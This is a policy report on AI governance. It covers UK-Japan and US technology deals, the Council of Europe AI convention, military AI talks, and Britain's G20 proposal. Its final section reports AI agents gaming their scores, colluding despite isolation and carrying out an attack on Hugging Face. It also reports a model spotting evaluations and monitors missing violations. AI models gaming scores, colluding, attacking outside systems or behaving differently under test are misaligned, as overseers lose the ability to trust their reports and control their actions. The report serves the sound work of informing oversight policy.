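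Britain has done better at exporting its institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, often set up with British help. The Byrne committee thinks Britain could also lead the world in selling AI assurance, the testing and certification of AI systems. Such services would be easier to sell if a British law required companies to use them, because assurance firms would have customers at home and a record to show foreign buyers.

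### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Britain and Japan have both signed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day. Japan, an observer at the Council, signed in February 2025.

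The convention requires governments to make sure AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, tell people, where the context calls for it, that they are dealing with an AI system, and provide remedies for serious violations of human rights. They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. Governments report to a conference of the parties on how they have complied, but the conference cannot fine a country or a company.

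The convention's terms are weakest on frontier developers. Its main obligations cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which could include guidelines like Japan's. The convention excludes national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and generally does not cover research on systems not yet available for use. It would therefore mostly not cover a developer testing a dangerous model internally.

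A signature shows only that a government intends to join. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify it. Neither Britain nor Japan had done so by the end of 2025. Ratifying would commit them to very little they do not already accept, and they could then cite a binding rule of their own when they ask other countries to accept one.

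## Agreements between the UK, Japan and the United States

Most of the AI agreements that Britain and Japan have made with individual governments are not legally binding. They signed a technology partnership with each other in June 2026, and each had signed one with the United States the previous autumn. Two governments can negotiate such a deal in months, whereas a treaty among dozens takes years. But the stronger side can also easily suspend the deal, as the United States did with Britain within three months of signing.

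### The Frontier Technology Partnership

Sanae Takaichi and Keir Starmer signed the UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership in London on 14 June 2026. *Japan-UK Frontier Technology Partnership*, the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers about a dozen fields, from quantum computing to nuclear decommissioning, and has one long paragraph on AI. The leaders wanted their countries to be "AI makers and not just AI takers".

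Outsiders can check three of the promises in that paragraph:

- to set up a high-level dialogue on AI
- to deepen cooperation between the two AI safety institutes, through the institutes' network
- to support Japan's plan to host an AI summit after Switzerland's in 2027.

A fourth, to promote the Hiroshima Process, is partly checkable. Britain could start by persuading British organisations to file reports, since none has yet.

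In the rest of the document, the two governments say they intend to promote ties between their "AI innovation ecosystems", explore ways to "interlock" their strengths in AI chips, and look for "synergies" in their work with developing countries. They set no budget or deadline for any of this, and a closing clause rules out legal obligations.

### Earlier partnerships

The 2026 agreement is the latest of many. The 2022 Digital Partnership created a council of ministers, which held its third meeting in January 2025, according to the UK government's *UK-Japan Digital Partnership* (2025). The Hiroshima Accord of May 2023 was a broad agreement on security, trade and technology. An industrial partnership followed in 2025, and ministers later widened it to include semiconductors and AI, according to Japan's economy ministry (METI, 2026). In January 2026 the two countries also formed a Strategic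 Cyber Partnership to share threat intelligence and good practice in protecting infrastructure. Digital Watch's *Japan and the United Kingdom expand cybersecurity cooperation* notes that this partnership too is non-binding.

These agreements produced regular meetings and some joint research, but no common rules on AI. The closest thing to a common rule covers the security of internet-connected products. The UK and Japan agreed in November 2025 to recognise each other's schemes, starting in January 2026, so a manufacturer that meets one country's basic requirements no longer has to prove that again in the other. The two countries could do something similar for AI testing, but they would first have to agree on what a test should show.

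### Progress since June

The partnership continued after Starmer's departure. In a telephone call on 20 August, Andy Burnham and Takaichi discussed strengthening it, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with Prime Minister Takaichi of Japan* (2026).

The main follow-up was a meeting of the joint science committee, which dates from a 1994 agreement, in Tokyo on 9 October. Ministers from both countries took part for the first time. *日英科学技術協力合同委が東京で13回目 初めて閣僚級が出席、量子・AIなど15分野の協力を列挙* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the committee listed cooperation in 15 fields and made AI one of four priorities. The two institutes are to work more closely on evaluating models and sharing information, and both governments repeated their support for a summit in Japan. The committee will meet in Britain in 2027 to check progress.

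That gives the partnership a review date, which the June text lacked. But the October promises on AI mostly repeat the June ones, and 春夏冬's detailed account does not mention the high-level dialogue. There is no public sign that the dialogue has taken place.

On 4 November Corin Robertson, Britain's next ambassador to Japan, called for closer cooperation on AI and semiconductors. Jiji Press's *Next British Envoy to Japan Calls for Stronger Cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Robertson also expected Britain to promote the safe use of AI during its G20 presidency, but announced no new project with Japan.

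### Do the two countries complement each other?

In June the two governments described Britain's strengths in software and research as complementary to Japan's in hardware and manufacturing. Chips are the best example, because Britain has good chip designers but no factory for the most advanced chips. Under a new agreement with the UK Semiconductor Centre, British firms will be able to have these chips made by Rapidus, a Japanese company, according to techUK's *The UK and Japan launch a Frontier Technology Partnership*. Rapidus is young, however, and has yet to show that it can make such chips reliably in large numbers.

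Britain also sells hardware to Japan. The British company ORCA Computing won an order to export a quantum computer there, which techUK counts among the first such exports anywhere. The division of labour is therefore less clear-cut than the governments suggest.

Neither Britain nor Japan supplies Nvidia's processors, a frontier model that it controls, or investment on an American scale. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* asks how sovereign Britain's infrastructure can be if American companies fund, design and operate it. Japan cannot solve that problem for Britain, because it depends on the United States for many of the same things.

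Britain and Japan are a better match in governance. Britain has experienced testers, and Japan has the Hiroshima Process and its contacts in Southeast Asia. If Japan taught British testing methods through its own programmes, both countries would gain influence they lack alone. The planned workshop in Thailand, which involves both, could be a start.

### The two American agreements

Donald Trump and Keir Starmer agreed the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit in September 2025. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Japan's science minister, Kimi Onoda, signed a similar memorandum with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, in Tokyo on 28 October. The texts are the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum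 of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025).

| | US-UK | US-Japan | UK-Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 18 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 14 June 2026 |
| Start | Tied to progress on a wider trade deal | On signature | No condition |
| AI policy | "Pro-innovation" frameworks | "Pro-innovation" frameworks, and harmonised practices where applicable | Hiroshima Process, and coordination on standards and regulation |
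| Safety institutes | Measurement, standards, understanding of advanced models, staff exchanges | Measurement, standards, understanding of advanced models and of uses in particular industries | Evaluation, through the institutes' network |
| AI exports | Chips, data centres and models | The same, plus software, applications and related standards | No specific promise |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |
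| Early December 2026 | Suspended in December 2025, talks resumed but unfinished | No reported suspension | Ministers reviewed it in October 2026 |

Under both American agreements, the British and Japanese institutes are to work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body. The shared mission is to promote "secure AI innovation" in the British text and "AI innovation by fostering a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem" in the Japanese one. Japan also agreed to "refocus" its institute's partnership with CAISI. The White House's summary of the British agreement, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), uses the same word, but the signed text does not.

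Japan's memorandum goes further on rules. Japan and the United States will explain their AI guidelines to each other, aiming to harmonise practices, and will strictly enforce existing controls on sensitive technology. In *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the White House said the two deals aim to "align regulatory and standards approaches". Neither American agreement mentions the Hiroshima Process.

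Analysts saw American commercial and strategic aims behind these terms. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia's *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments* identifies exports as Washington's core objective. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) describes the British deal as partly an attempt to set international standards before China can. A critic quoted in IT Pro's *It's a strikingly unequal partnership* said, "The UK gets capacity; the U.S. gets the standard." The warning about dependence on American suppliers is fair, but the memorandum does not oblige Britain to adopt any American standard.

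### How Washington suspended the British deal

The British memorandum was to take effect "alongside substantive progress" on a separate May 2025 trade deal. This clause let the United States hold back cooperation on AI because of an unrelated dispute.

The disputes already existed when the trade deal was announced. At the time, the US trade representative's *Fact Sheet* described Britain's digital services tax as "discriminatory" and called for its prompt removal. The tax takes 2 percent of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raises about £800 million a year, much of it from American companies. In late 2025 the chancellor confirmed that Britain would keep it.

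On 16 December British officials confirmed that Washington had paused the technology deal. According to a New York Times report relayed in Business Recorder's *US pauses implementation of USD40bn technology deal with Britain*, American officials were frustrated by Britain's digital tax, its food rules and the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect users from harmful content. A British official told City AM that this was "hardball negotiating" and that Britain would stand its ground (*US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*).

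By the following August, Britain had softened its position. Trump had threatened a 100 percent tariff on any country with a digital services tax, and his administration had warned Britain that this was "not a bluff". *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reports that Britain then signalled that it might reconsider its tax. Britain had not promised to abolish the tax, and preferred to replace it once there was a global solution. The EU faced the same threat and refused to change its position, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026).

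Talks on the technology deal restarted in February but were still stuck on the tax and online safety in late October, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). Some of the promised investment had been lost by then. Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a supercomputer in Loughton, Essex, which companies had unveiled during Trump's visit. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) links that decision to delays in connecting the site to the grid, so American pressure does not explain all of the lost investment.

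Japan avoided a similar suspension. Its memorandum took effect on signature, and it had already settled its main tariff dispute with Washington in July 2025, in effect making its concessions before it signed. On the day Onoda signed the memorandum, Trump and Takaichi issued *Implementation of the Agreement* (2025), a White House statement confirming the tariff and investment deal. The deal did not protect Japan from the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models, which cut off both Japanese and British users.

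Both countries face another risk from Trump, who on 20 November threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. *Trump Threatens to Tax Tech Firms That Build Data Centers* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that he gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with his staff. The tax would undercut the investment that accompanied his deal with Britain.

### Do American ties limit what they can say?

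The agreements with the United States do not prevent Britain or Japan from passing an AI law. Their term "pro-innovation" is loose enough that most governments would apply it to their own rules. The agreements also did not cause the light regulation each country has now. Japan passed its AI Promotion Act five months before signing, and Britain had been delaying its AI bill since 2024.

Britain and Japan have both kept working on frontier risks. Two months after Japan agreed to refocus its AI Safety Institute's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on innovation, Prime Minister Takaichi ordered the institute's expansion. Britain is asking the G20 for an AI safety agreement while still trying to revive its technology deal with the US administration, which rejects global governance of AI.

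The pressure is greater when a government wants to enforce rules. Kirkwood describes a February 2025 memorandum in which the White House threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that it considered discriminatory against American companies. The Online Safety Act applies to companies from every country, yet the US government treated it as a trade problem. A British law on the most powerful AI models would affect almost exclusively American companies, so it could easily provoke the same complaint.

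There is no public evidence that this threat has stopped a British AI bill. Jonathan Reynolds gave a different reason, the fear of losing access to models. But a minister deciding whether to introduce a bill now has to consider the cost to car or steel exporters as well as to AI companies. Japan would have to consider the same costs if its review of the AI Promotion Act led to compulsory testing.

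Trade disputes need not disrupt technology cooperation. At the June summit, Takaichi complained to Starmer about British tariffs on Japanese steel, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Japan-UK Summit Meeting and Working Lunch (Summary)*, but the two leaders still signed their partnership. Neither side was strong enough to make cooperation conditional on getting its way on trade.

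### Do bilateral deals lead to wider rules?

After the suspension, the British research group BISI predicted in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* that Britain would look for more partners in Europe and Asia. Britain has done so, although it had already begun looking. On the day officials confirmed the suspension, Kanishka Narayan was in Seoul for a meeting of Britain's digital partnership with South Korea, which the UK government describes in *UK-Republic of Korea Digital Partnership Forum* (2025). Shepherd's *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (2026) reports that in November 2026 British industry welcomed proposals for a digital partnership with the EU that would cover AI and cybersecurity.

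On 28 October 2026 Takaichi and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to create a high-level AI dialogue and work together towards a summit in Japan, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*. Britain had promised almost the same two things in June. Such dialogues could help Japan build support for a summit text before the other governments arrive, but they will not by themselves produce a common rule.

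Proposals for cooperation between Britain and Canada are more ambitious. In 2024 RUSI's *Collaborative AI Governance*, by Ann Fitz-Gerald, Carsten Maple and Halyna Padalko, suggested starting with the two countries and then adding others, possibly including Japan, to form a coalition that could influence global standards. RUSI's 2026 commentary *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, by Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern, turns this into a plan for shared standards, testing, public purchasing, military trials and staff exchanges. Companies could then certify a product once and sell it in both countries.

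A shared market would give the group some of the power it lacks. Britain and Canada together have about 110 million people, roughly a quarter of the EU's population. With Japan they would have about 230 million, or about half the EU's. But governments would still have to enforce the shared standard. The plan is mainly meant to spread the use of AI, so it is more likely to help with hospital software than with a frontier developer that refused a test.

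Separate agreements can also become unmanageable. Linking every pair among the ten members of the institutes' network would take 45 of them:

10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45

Britain and Japan avoided some of this problem by having their institutes cooperate through the network, where the other eight members can use the results. They also tied their partnership to the Hiroshima Process. A bilateral deal can contribute to wider rules when it feeds into a shared method or code.

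McKenzie (2025) observed that the United States signed very similar agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea within six weeks. The agreements spread a common approach, but each partner negotiated alone with the United States and gained no say over the terms offered to the others. If Britain and Japan had negotiated together, they might have resisted the clause that tied Britain's AI cooperation to trade, but Japan had little reason to help because its own agreement had no such clause.

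## Rules for military AI

The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. Governments discuss military AI mainly in two other forums. One is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. The summits cover every military use of AI, from logistics to targeting, and produce voluntary texts. The other is a set of UN talks in Geneva, which could end in a treaty but cover only autonomous weapons, meaning those that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Middle powers have done much of the work in both forums, while the largest military powers have resisted firm commitments.

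### Three summits on military AI

The first REAIM summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a Call to Action that mostly records concerns (REAIM, 2023). Its endorsers admitted that they could not foresee everything military AI would do, promised to work to keep humans responsible for decisions, and invited states to write national strategies. The 57 listed endorsers included Britain, Japan, the United States and China (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The text was so general that none of them had much reason to refuse it.

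Britain co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, with South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya. The Blueprint for Action, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), identified uses that deserve particular attention, such as AI-enabled weapons, software that advises commanders in combat, and cyber operations. It also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sixty-one countries endorsed it, including Britain, Japan and the United States, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

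China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the text. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) suggests that Beijing wanted to stay free to compete with the United States and preferred UN-led frameworks. The nuclear passage was probably not the main obstacle, since Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden two months later that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

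The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced the most practical text, the Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026). It calls on governments to review the legality of new weapons, test AI systems for defined uses, train operators before they use a system in the field, keep audit trails and report incidents. It also warns that AI could advance faster than the methods for checking it. It does not mention nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that an expert commission set up by the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

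Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Others joined later, but the United States and China are not among the 45 names listed in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

| Summit | Text | Endorsers | UK | Japan | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
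| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing. An adviser to the summit said that other governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even though the text was still voluntary. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want restrictions but fear accepting tighter limits than their adversaries.

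Britain and Japan signed the non-binding principles in A Coruña, although the United States did not. A year earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement from the civilian AI summit in Paris, so its signature in A Coruña is evidence that it will sometimes endorse AI principles that Washington rejects.

The Netherlands and South Korea have a stronger claim to leadership on military AI than Britain or Japan. They started the REAIM summits and then sponsored two UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject, which took it to governments that had not endorsed the summit texts. There is little evidence that REAIM has led any country to change or cancel a weapon. RSIS noted in February that the third summit had ended with no sign of a fourth.

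### The American declaration

On the last day of the summit in The Hague, the Biden administration launched its own text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It requires military AI to comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit suffering in war, and to operate within a responsible human chain of command. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) explains that the administration wanted more detail than the summit text offered.

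The South China Morning Post reported in November 2023 that Britain and Japan were among the early endorsers, but China was not. The total soon reached 47, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The endorsers held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal.

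The other endorsers can still follow the declaration, but the United States, its sponsor, has changed course. Under its 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of War aims to put frontier models into military use within 30 days of their public release, and it considers moving too slowly a greater danger than imperfect alignment. The declaration had the most powerful sponsor of any text on military AI, but it lasted about two years as an active process. REAIM, with weaker sponsors, was still producing texts in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations paper *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* suggests that REAIM could take over some of the declaration's training work, and that middle powers should not worry about how far the United States and China take part.

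### What Britain and Japan want

Britain and Japan have both preferred to apply existing law to autonomous weapons instead of writing a new treaty. In 2022 Britain proposed that the Geneva talks produce a document explaining how humanitarian law already covers these weapons. That year its Ministry of Defence also promised not to field weapons that choose and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase lets the degree of human control vary with the situation. A ship's defences may have to fire at incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot, while in an attack on a target in a town there is more reason for human judgement and usually more time for it.

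The weakness of Britain's policy is that outsiders cannot easily tell when the government has broken its promise. A House of Lords committee asked the government in December 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. A state that says it has no fully autonomous weapons should be able to say what would count as one, even though definitions age badly and a poor one could ban useful defences or miss dangerous new weapons.

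Japan told the UN in May 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement. It also said that nobody should use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), Japan wanted "effective rules" instead of legally binding provisions. This position leaves room for weapons with some human involvement, and Japan's defence ministry published guidelines for research on such systems in 2025.

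The two countries also submitted draft articles together in Geneva in March 2023, along with the United States, Australia, Canada, Poland and South Korea. The draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and encouraged limits on where, for how long and against what targets other autonomous weapons could operate. Similar limits appear in the experts' text of September 2026. Britain and Japan can take some credit for this, but the Red Cross had been proposing such limits since 2021.

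Japan's main argument against a treaty is that the countries with advanced weapons would need to join. A treaty binds only the states that join, so if Japan joined and its neighbours China, Russia and North Korea did not, the treaty would limit Japan's forces but not theirs.

Supporters of a treaty can point to the 1997 ban on landmines, which Britain and Japan joined although the United States, Russia and China did not. Many countries destroyed their stocks, and the mines became harder to justify. But several European members have since left the ban because they fear Russia. Their departure supports Japan's doubts about a treaty that a hostile neighbour has not joined. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to give up than mines, because militaries expect far more from them.

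### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Governments add a protocol for each type of weapon they want to restrict. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Netherlands adopted a report containing the elements of a possible agreement. The report's definition of autonomous weapons excludes cases in which a person decides the specific target and the timing of the attack. Under the report, commanders should limit the scale, duration and area of an operation and be able to stop a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against "automation bias", the tendency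 to trust a machine too readily.

Before that final session ended, 76 states, including 70 members of the convention, had supported negotiations based on the text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution calling on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine countries, including China, abstained.

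The convention's members then had several proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol quickly, because repeating the old discussions would delay it. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed slower negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States preferred a voluntary text, which governments could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians.

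| | Planned text | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Voluntary text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Legal force left open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

On 21 November the members told the experts to write an international instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Russia had argued that existing law was enough and raised procedural objections, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members could not adopt the conference's agenda or rules of procedure.

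The decision is a step forward, because the experts' previous task was only to list what an instrument might contain. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. It has also criticised the September text for mostly restating general law. It wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict, but the experts had not agreed on either ban.

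The outcome suits Britain and Japan because it keeps every country in the talks without committing them to a treaty. Each spoke at least five times in the March session, but 日本時事新聞 found no published record of what Japan said in November. Other middle powers did more of the visible brokering. The Netherlands managed the experts' text, Brazil gathered support for it, and the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the final compromise.

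### Building bridges through the supply chain

*Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026), published by the Japan Institute of International Affairs, a think tank in Tokyo, makes the case for a more ambitious role. It argues that governments discuss military AI in two separate groups. One group wants to use new systems before its rivals do and measures success by speed, while the other wants legal checks, testing and human oversight first. The groups use different terms and mostly meet in different places, so another declaration will not bring them together.

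Ariga proposes that middle powers seek safeguards for military AI through Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, where the United States needs their chips, equipment and data centres. Members could agree on common requirements for testing, documentation and incident reporting, and limit joint projects to suppliers that meet them. They could also set shared standards for military data, because one country's bad data could corrupt a model that all of them use. These safeguards would be in place before a military buys a system, when changes are still relatively easy.

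The proposal is practical, and common tests would help allied forces work together. But the United States is trying to remove the kind of review that Ariga wants to add. Members could make cooperation conditional on safeguards, but they also want American models, military equipment and protection. Ariga recognises this dependence and compares it with that of foreign buyers of the F-35 fighter, who rely on software and support that Washington controls. The plan would have a better chance if it began with tests that made systems more reliable in combat, because the American military needs those too.

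Ariga considers South Korea and the Netherlands especially well placed to do this, because both are important to Pax Silica and to REAIM. Japan has similar strengths in the chip supply chain. Britain has less to offer in chips, although UK AISI's experience could help allies design the tests.

### Britain's military plans

Britain's own practice may make it a less convincing advocate. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (October 2026, on the defence website War on the Rocks), Cole and Wilkinson argue that investment in military AI could undermine security unless the government adds safeguards such as mandatory testing and more openness about how it uses these systems.

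The government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. On 24 August Andy Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. On 22 September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson report fears in Westminster of an American "kill switch" that would let Washington disable systems British forces had come to depend on.

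In July 2026, a Russian drone reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians with no human involved. In Iran, an American strike hit a school after an algorithm had reportedly identified it as a target from old data, and the people checking the target missed the error. If that account is right, a promise of human involvement needs to ensure that the people involved have current information, time to question the algorithm's output and the authority to stop the attack.

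British forces already have a policy on responsible AI and review the legality of new weapons. Mandatory testing could delay equipment that troops need, and publishing the results might reveal weaknesses to an enemy. To reduce that risk, the government could let an independent body inspect the tests in secret and publish only whether a system had passed.

### The alliance and the joint fighter

The Netherlands and South Korea created REAIM while allied with the United States, and an ally may even find it easier to get American officials to listen. Britain and Japan could help bring the United States into a voluntary agreement, but they have taken a side on the main question in Geneva, so countries that want a treaty have reason to see them as opponents of one.

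Japan and Britain are also developing a fighter with Italy through the Global Combat Air Programme, which the three countries launched in December 2022. The fighter is planned to enter service in 2035 and fly with uncrewed aircraft. It will replace Japan's F-2s and the Typhoons of Britain and Italy. All three governments therefore have a commercial and military interest in rules that allow a good deal of autonomy. A government asked to accept limits on its own drones could reasonably question their neutrality.

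The fighter could also make Britain and Japan more independent of the United States. Japan wanted the freedom to modify the aircraft without American permission, and the partners will have more control over its software than they have over the F-35's. But this independence would be only partial, because Japan agreed in 2023 to work with the United States on AI research for the uncrewed aircraft that could accompany the fighter.

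Britain, Japan and Italy all endorsed the Pathways to Action. They could agree on how to test their joint fighter's AI, which decisions a person must make and what records to keep, then publish as much of this as security allows. They could also require export customers to follow the same rules. That would slow them somewhat and perhaps lose them some sales, but it would give other countries a working example to copy.

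## The UK's proposed G20 agreement on AI

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the year to negotiate an agreement on AI safety. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Japan and the EU, so it brings together most of the governments that matter for frontier AI in a much smaller group than the UN.

On 22 September 2026, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal on AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026) reports that he thought governments, rather than technology companies, had to make the biggest decisions about AI. The same day, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A broker needs both sides to want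 a deal, and Trump, whose country has most of the leading developers, had said he did not want one.

Burnham has made an AI agreement a more urgent subject for the G20, but India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, suggested one first. At the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, Modi called for a "global compact on AI" with human oversight, transparency, safety by design, and bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism, according to the Deccan Herald. The Trump administration opposed international oversight then too.

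He gave more detail about his plan on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other Commons committees question the prime minister. He called for agreement on four principles, which he wants the G20 to adopt as the Manchester Compact, and said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

Three days earlier a cyberattack had led the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools but that there was no evidence they had taken personal data, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). The attack made his warning easier to explain, but it involved people misusing AI, whereas his main argument was that companies might lose control of AI as they use it to build its successors.

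### UK AISI's letter

Burnham based that argument on a four-page letter dated 29 November from de Zoete and Burnikell, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute. The letter, which he published the next day, is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, distinguishes this from what companies already do, which is to have AI agents write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments while people set the priorities and judge the results. Better models can do more of this research, which in turn produces better models. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next, so a fault in one model could pass to its successor without anyone noticing.

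The letter's evidence comes largely from the companies:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents' work for each day an OpenAI researcher works | Half an eight-hour day, early 2026 | Nearly six eight-hour days |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI, with people supervising | Under 1 percent, February 2026 | 26 percent |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve, as estimated by METR | Baseline, March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice the baseline |

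These figures appear in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter. OpenAI's figure measures the quantity of work, and an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. But the figure nearly doubled in under three months, if OpenAI counted the same way both times. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that the company had put it at three days in early September.

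METR's estimate is more independent because METR does not sell models, but it is imprecise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the true speed-up could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate their progress. In a letter quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, acknowledged that some people dismiss the warnings as "marketing hype" before a stock market listing.

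The evidence about oversight is harder to dismiss as advertising, because it reflects badly on the companies. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people read about 50 of them. Automated monitors are also unreliable. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19 percent of known violations, and 51 percent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made bad behaviour look justified.

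Testing has a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In 85 percent of UK AISI's test runs, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being evaluated, although the testers had tried to disguise this.

The letter adds that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, worked together for five days to manipulate their scores, and that about 700 of them then carried out the Hugging Face attack. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. This was a real failure of control at a leading developer, and it happened without recursive self-improvement.

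De Zoete and Burnikell call it "highly uncertain" how far the automation of AI research will go, including whether AI will ever improve itself without people. Burnham read this passage to the committee, and Byrne (2026) reproduces it in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. De Zoete and Burnikell believe, also with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. They are more definite about present safety techniques and see "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

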